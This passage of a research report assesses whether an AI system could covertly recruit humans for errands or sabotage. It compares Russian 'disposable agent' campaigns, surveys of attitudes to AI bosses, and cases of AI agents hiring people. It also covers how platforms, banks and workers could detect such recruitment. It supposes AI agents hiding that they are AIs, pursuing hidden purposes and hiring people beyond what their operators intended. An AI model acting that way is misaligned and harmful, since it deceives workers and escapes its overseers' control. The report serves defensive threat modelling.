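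Sustaining a sabotage campaign for years may require recruiters who stay out of reach and someone who keeps paying, which is how Russia can lose agents again and again. Russia also benefits from failures, because even a botched attack can frighten people, use up police time and reveal how quickly the authorities respond, as RUSI's experts pointed out. An AI system that needed equipment bought or a server kept running would get nothing from a botched job. The saboteurs are therefore good evidence that such a system could recruit people, but not that it could depend on them.

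### How people might react to an AI employer

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of the 1,397 American adults it surveyed in March were unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedule. Another 15% were willing, and the margin of error was 3.3 percentage points.

People's behavior is less clear-cut. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would match them with employers. That gives an AI recruiter a reason to keep quiet about being an AI, much as Luna did. But most of the people who would otherwise have taken part still did, and being matched by an AI is a smaller step than working for one.

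The experiments on wrongdoing disagree with each other:

| Experiment | What people knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, 1,701 people in four studies | Whether their supervisor was an AI or a human | They followed unethical instructions from the AI less often |
| *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) | Whether advice to be dishonest came from an AI or a human | It made no difference |
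| Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, 382 people working inside the game Minecraft | Whether an AI, a human or both managed them | The AI cut wages by 40% without harming motivation |

The first two findings may differ because one involved instructions and the other advice. Lanz and colleagues found that people's sense of whether the supervisor had a mind helped explain their resistance. Someone who already wants to cheat may welcome an excuse from any source. In the second experiment, humans had also screened the AI advice for quality, and the models were much weaker than today's. Dong and colleagues think their workers accepted the lower pay because a harsh judgement from an AI upset them less than one from a person. They warn that this could allow "silent exploitation".

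None of these experiments covers the most relevant situation, in which someone has already done a few jobs and then learns that the employer is an AI with a hidden purpose. The anecdotes suggest that the hidden purpose could matter more than the fact that the employer is an AI. The reporter Reece Rogers knew that an AI agent had offered him the flower delivery. He stopped answering only when he realised that it was a publicity stunt, and felt "a bit hoodwinked", according to Futurism. Felix Johnson told Moneywise that he was impressed and "a little jarred" to be hired by an AI, and he took the job. One of his colleagues at the shop told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had.

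Finding out about the AI would therefore probably make some workers quit, perhaps many of those running innocent errands, but it is unlikely to stop someone who has agreed to set fires for a stranger.

### What the cases suggest for detection

Platforms and model providers are best placed to notice that separate errands belong together, because each worker sees only one. Checking messages one at a time is unlikely to be enough. Gressel and colleagues ran three popular content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. None of the filters correctly identified a single conversation, because the messages were friendly, although one filter had flagged 98% of tax scams. The researchers recommend looking at how a whole conversation develops. The equivalent for hired errands would be to compare tasks across accounts for shared payments or instructions.

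Somebody also has to report what they find. After journalists exposed the channels that advertised "Privet Bot", Telegram blocked several of them in some EU countries, but people could still open them in a web browser. The company told UNITED24 Media that no EU authority had officially reported the channels. Telegram could have looked for the channels itself, so this may be an excuse, but if it is true, the authorities failed to take an easy step.

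For banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, the broker's wallet in the GRU case is the most useful example. A single $1,000 payment isn't suspicious, and a bank can't investigate every one, but three from a wallet that has already paid a saboteur are suspicious. RUSI argues that this pattern could reveal new saboteurs while they are still active, if police and private analysts share what they know in time. It wants investigators to follow the money from the start of a case, and says that some now see this as a delay. The places where people turn cryptocurrency into cash also need better identity checks.

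Prosecutors can lose the connection as well. RUSI warns that courts often treat a saboteur's fire as an isolated arson. If investigators then close the case, they may never ask who else was being paid by the account that paid the saboteur.

An employer's staff might unknowingly be working for a hidden principal, as at Crypto, where engineers who noticed weak algorithms could complain only to managers who knew the secret. A way to report outside the chain of command might have helped, though the former head of development went to the Swiss police without result. A company's own AI agents might also hire people in ways the company never intended. Andon Labs has humans review dismissals, and its co-founder told The Next Web that it would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. Reviewing every decision gets harder as the number of people involved grows. An AI agent on RentAHuman picked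 one person from about 70 candidates to release a lobster, and its anonymous operators told Futurism that there were "too many applicants to manage closely".

Graves suggests that intelligence agencies recheck their AI systems regularly, as they do with cleared staff, and record what each system has touched so they can assess any damage later. A company whose AI agents can spend money could similarly record whom the agents hired and for what.

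Only workers see the odd request itself. The Insider's *German security services launch campaign against Russian recruitment of “disposable agents”* reports that Germany's security services now run a campaign called "Don't Become a Disposable Agent". Ukraine's security service (SSU, 2026) says that it and the police uncovered dozens of attempts this year in which Russian callers posed as Ukrainian officers. Some of the callers had used customer data from online shops, so a caller who knows your details isn't necessarily genuine.

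Workers can ask which company or person is legally responsible for the job and check the answer through a phone number or register that the recruiter didn't supply. This is more useful than asking whether the employer is an AI, which may not help because an AI can lie. An honest employer that uses an AI manager can easily name who is responsible, but a front company could too, so the check would catch only the less careful fronts.

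Warnings probably work best if they appeal to self-interest. Some of RUSI's experts wanted potential recruits to be warned that their recruiters would treat them as expendable and wouldn't protect them. RUSI also recommends rewards for reporting suspicious offers. Someone who has already taken money for a few small jobs has more to lose by calling the police than Anna in Lithuania did, so the authorities would help by making clear how they treat people who report early.
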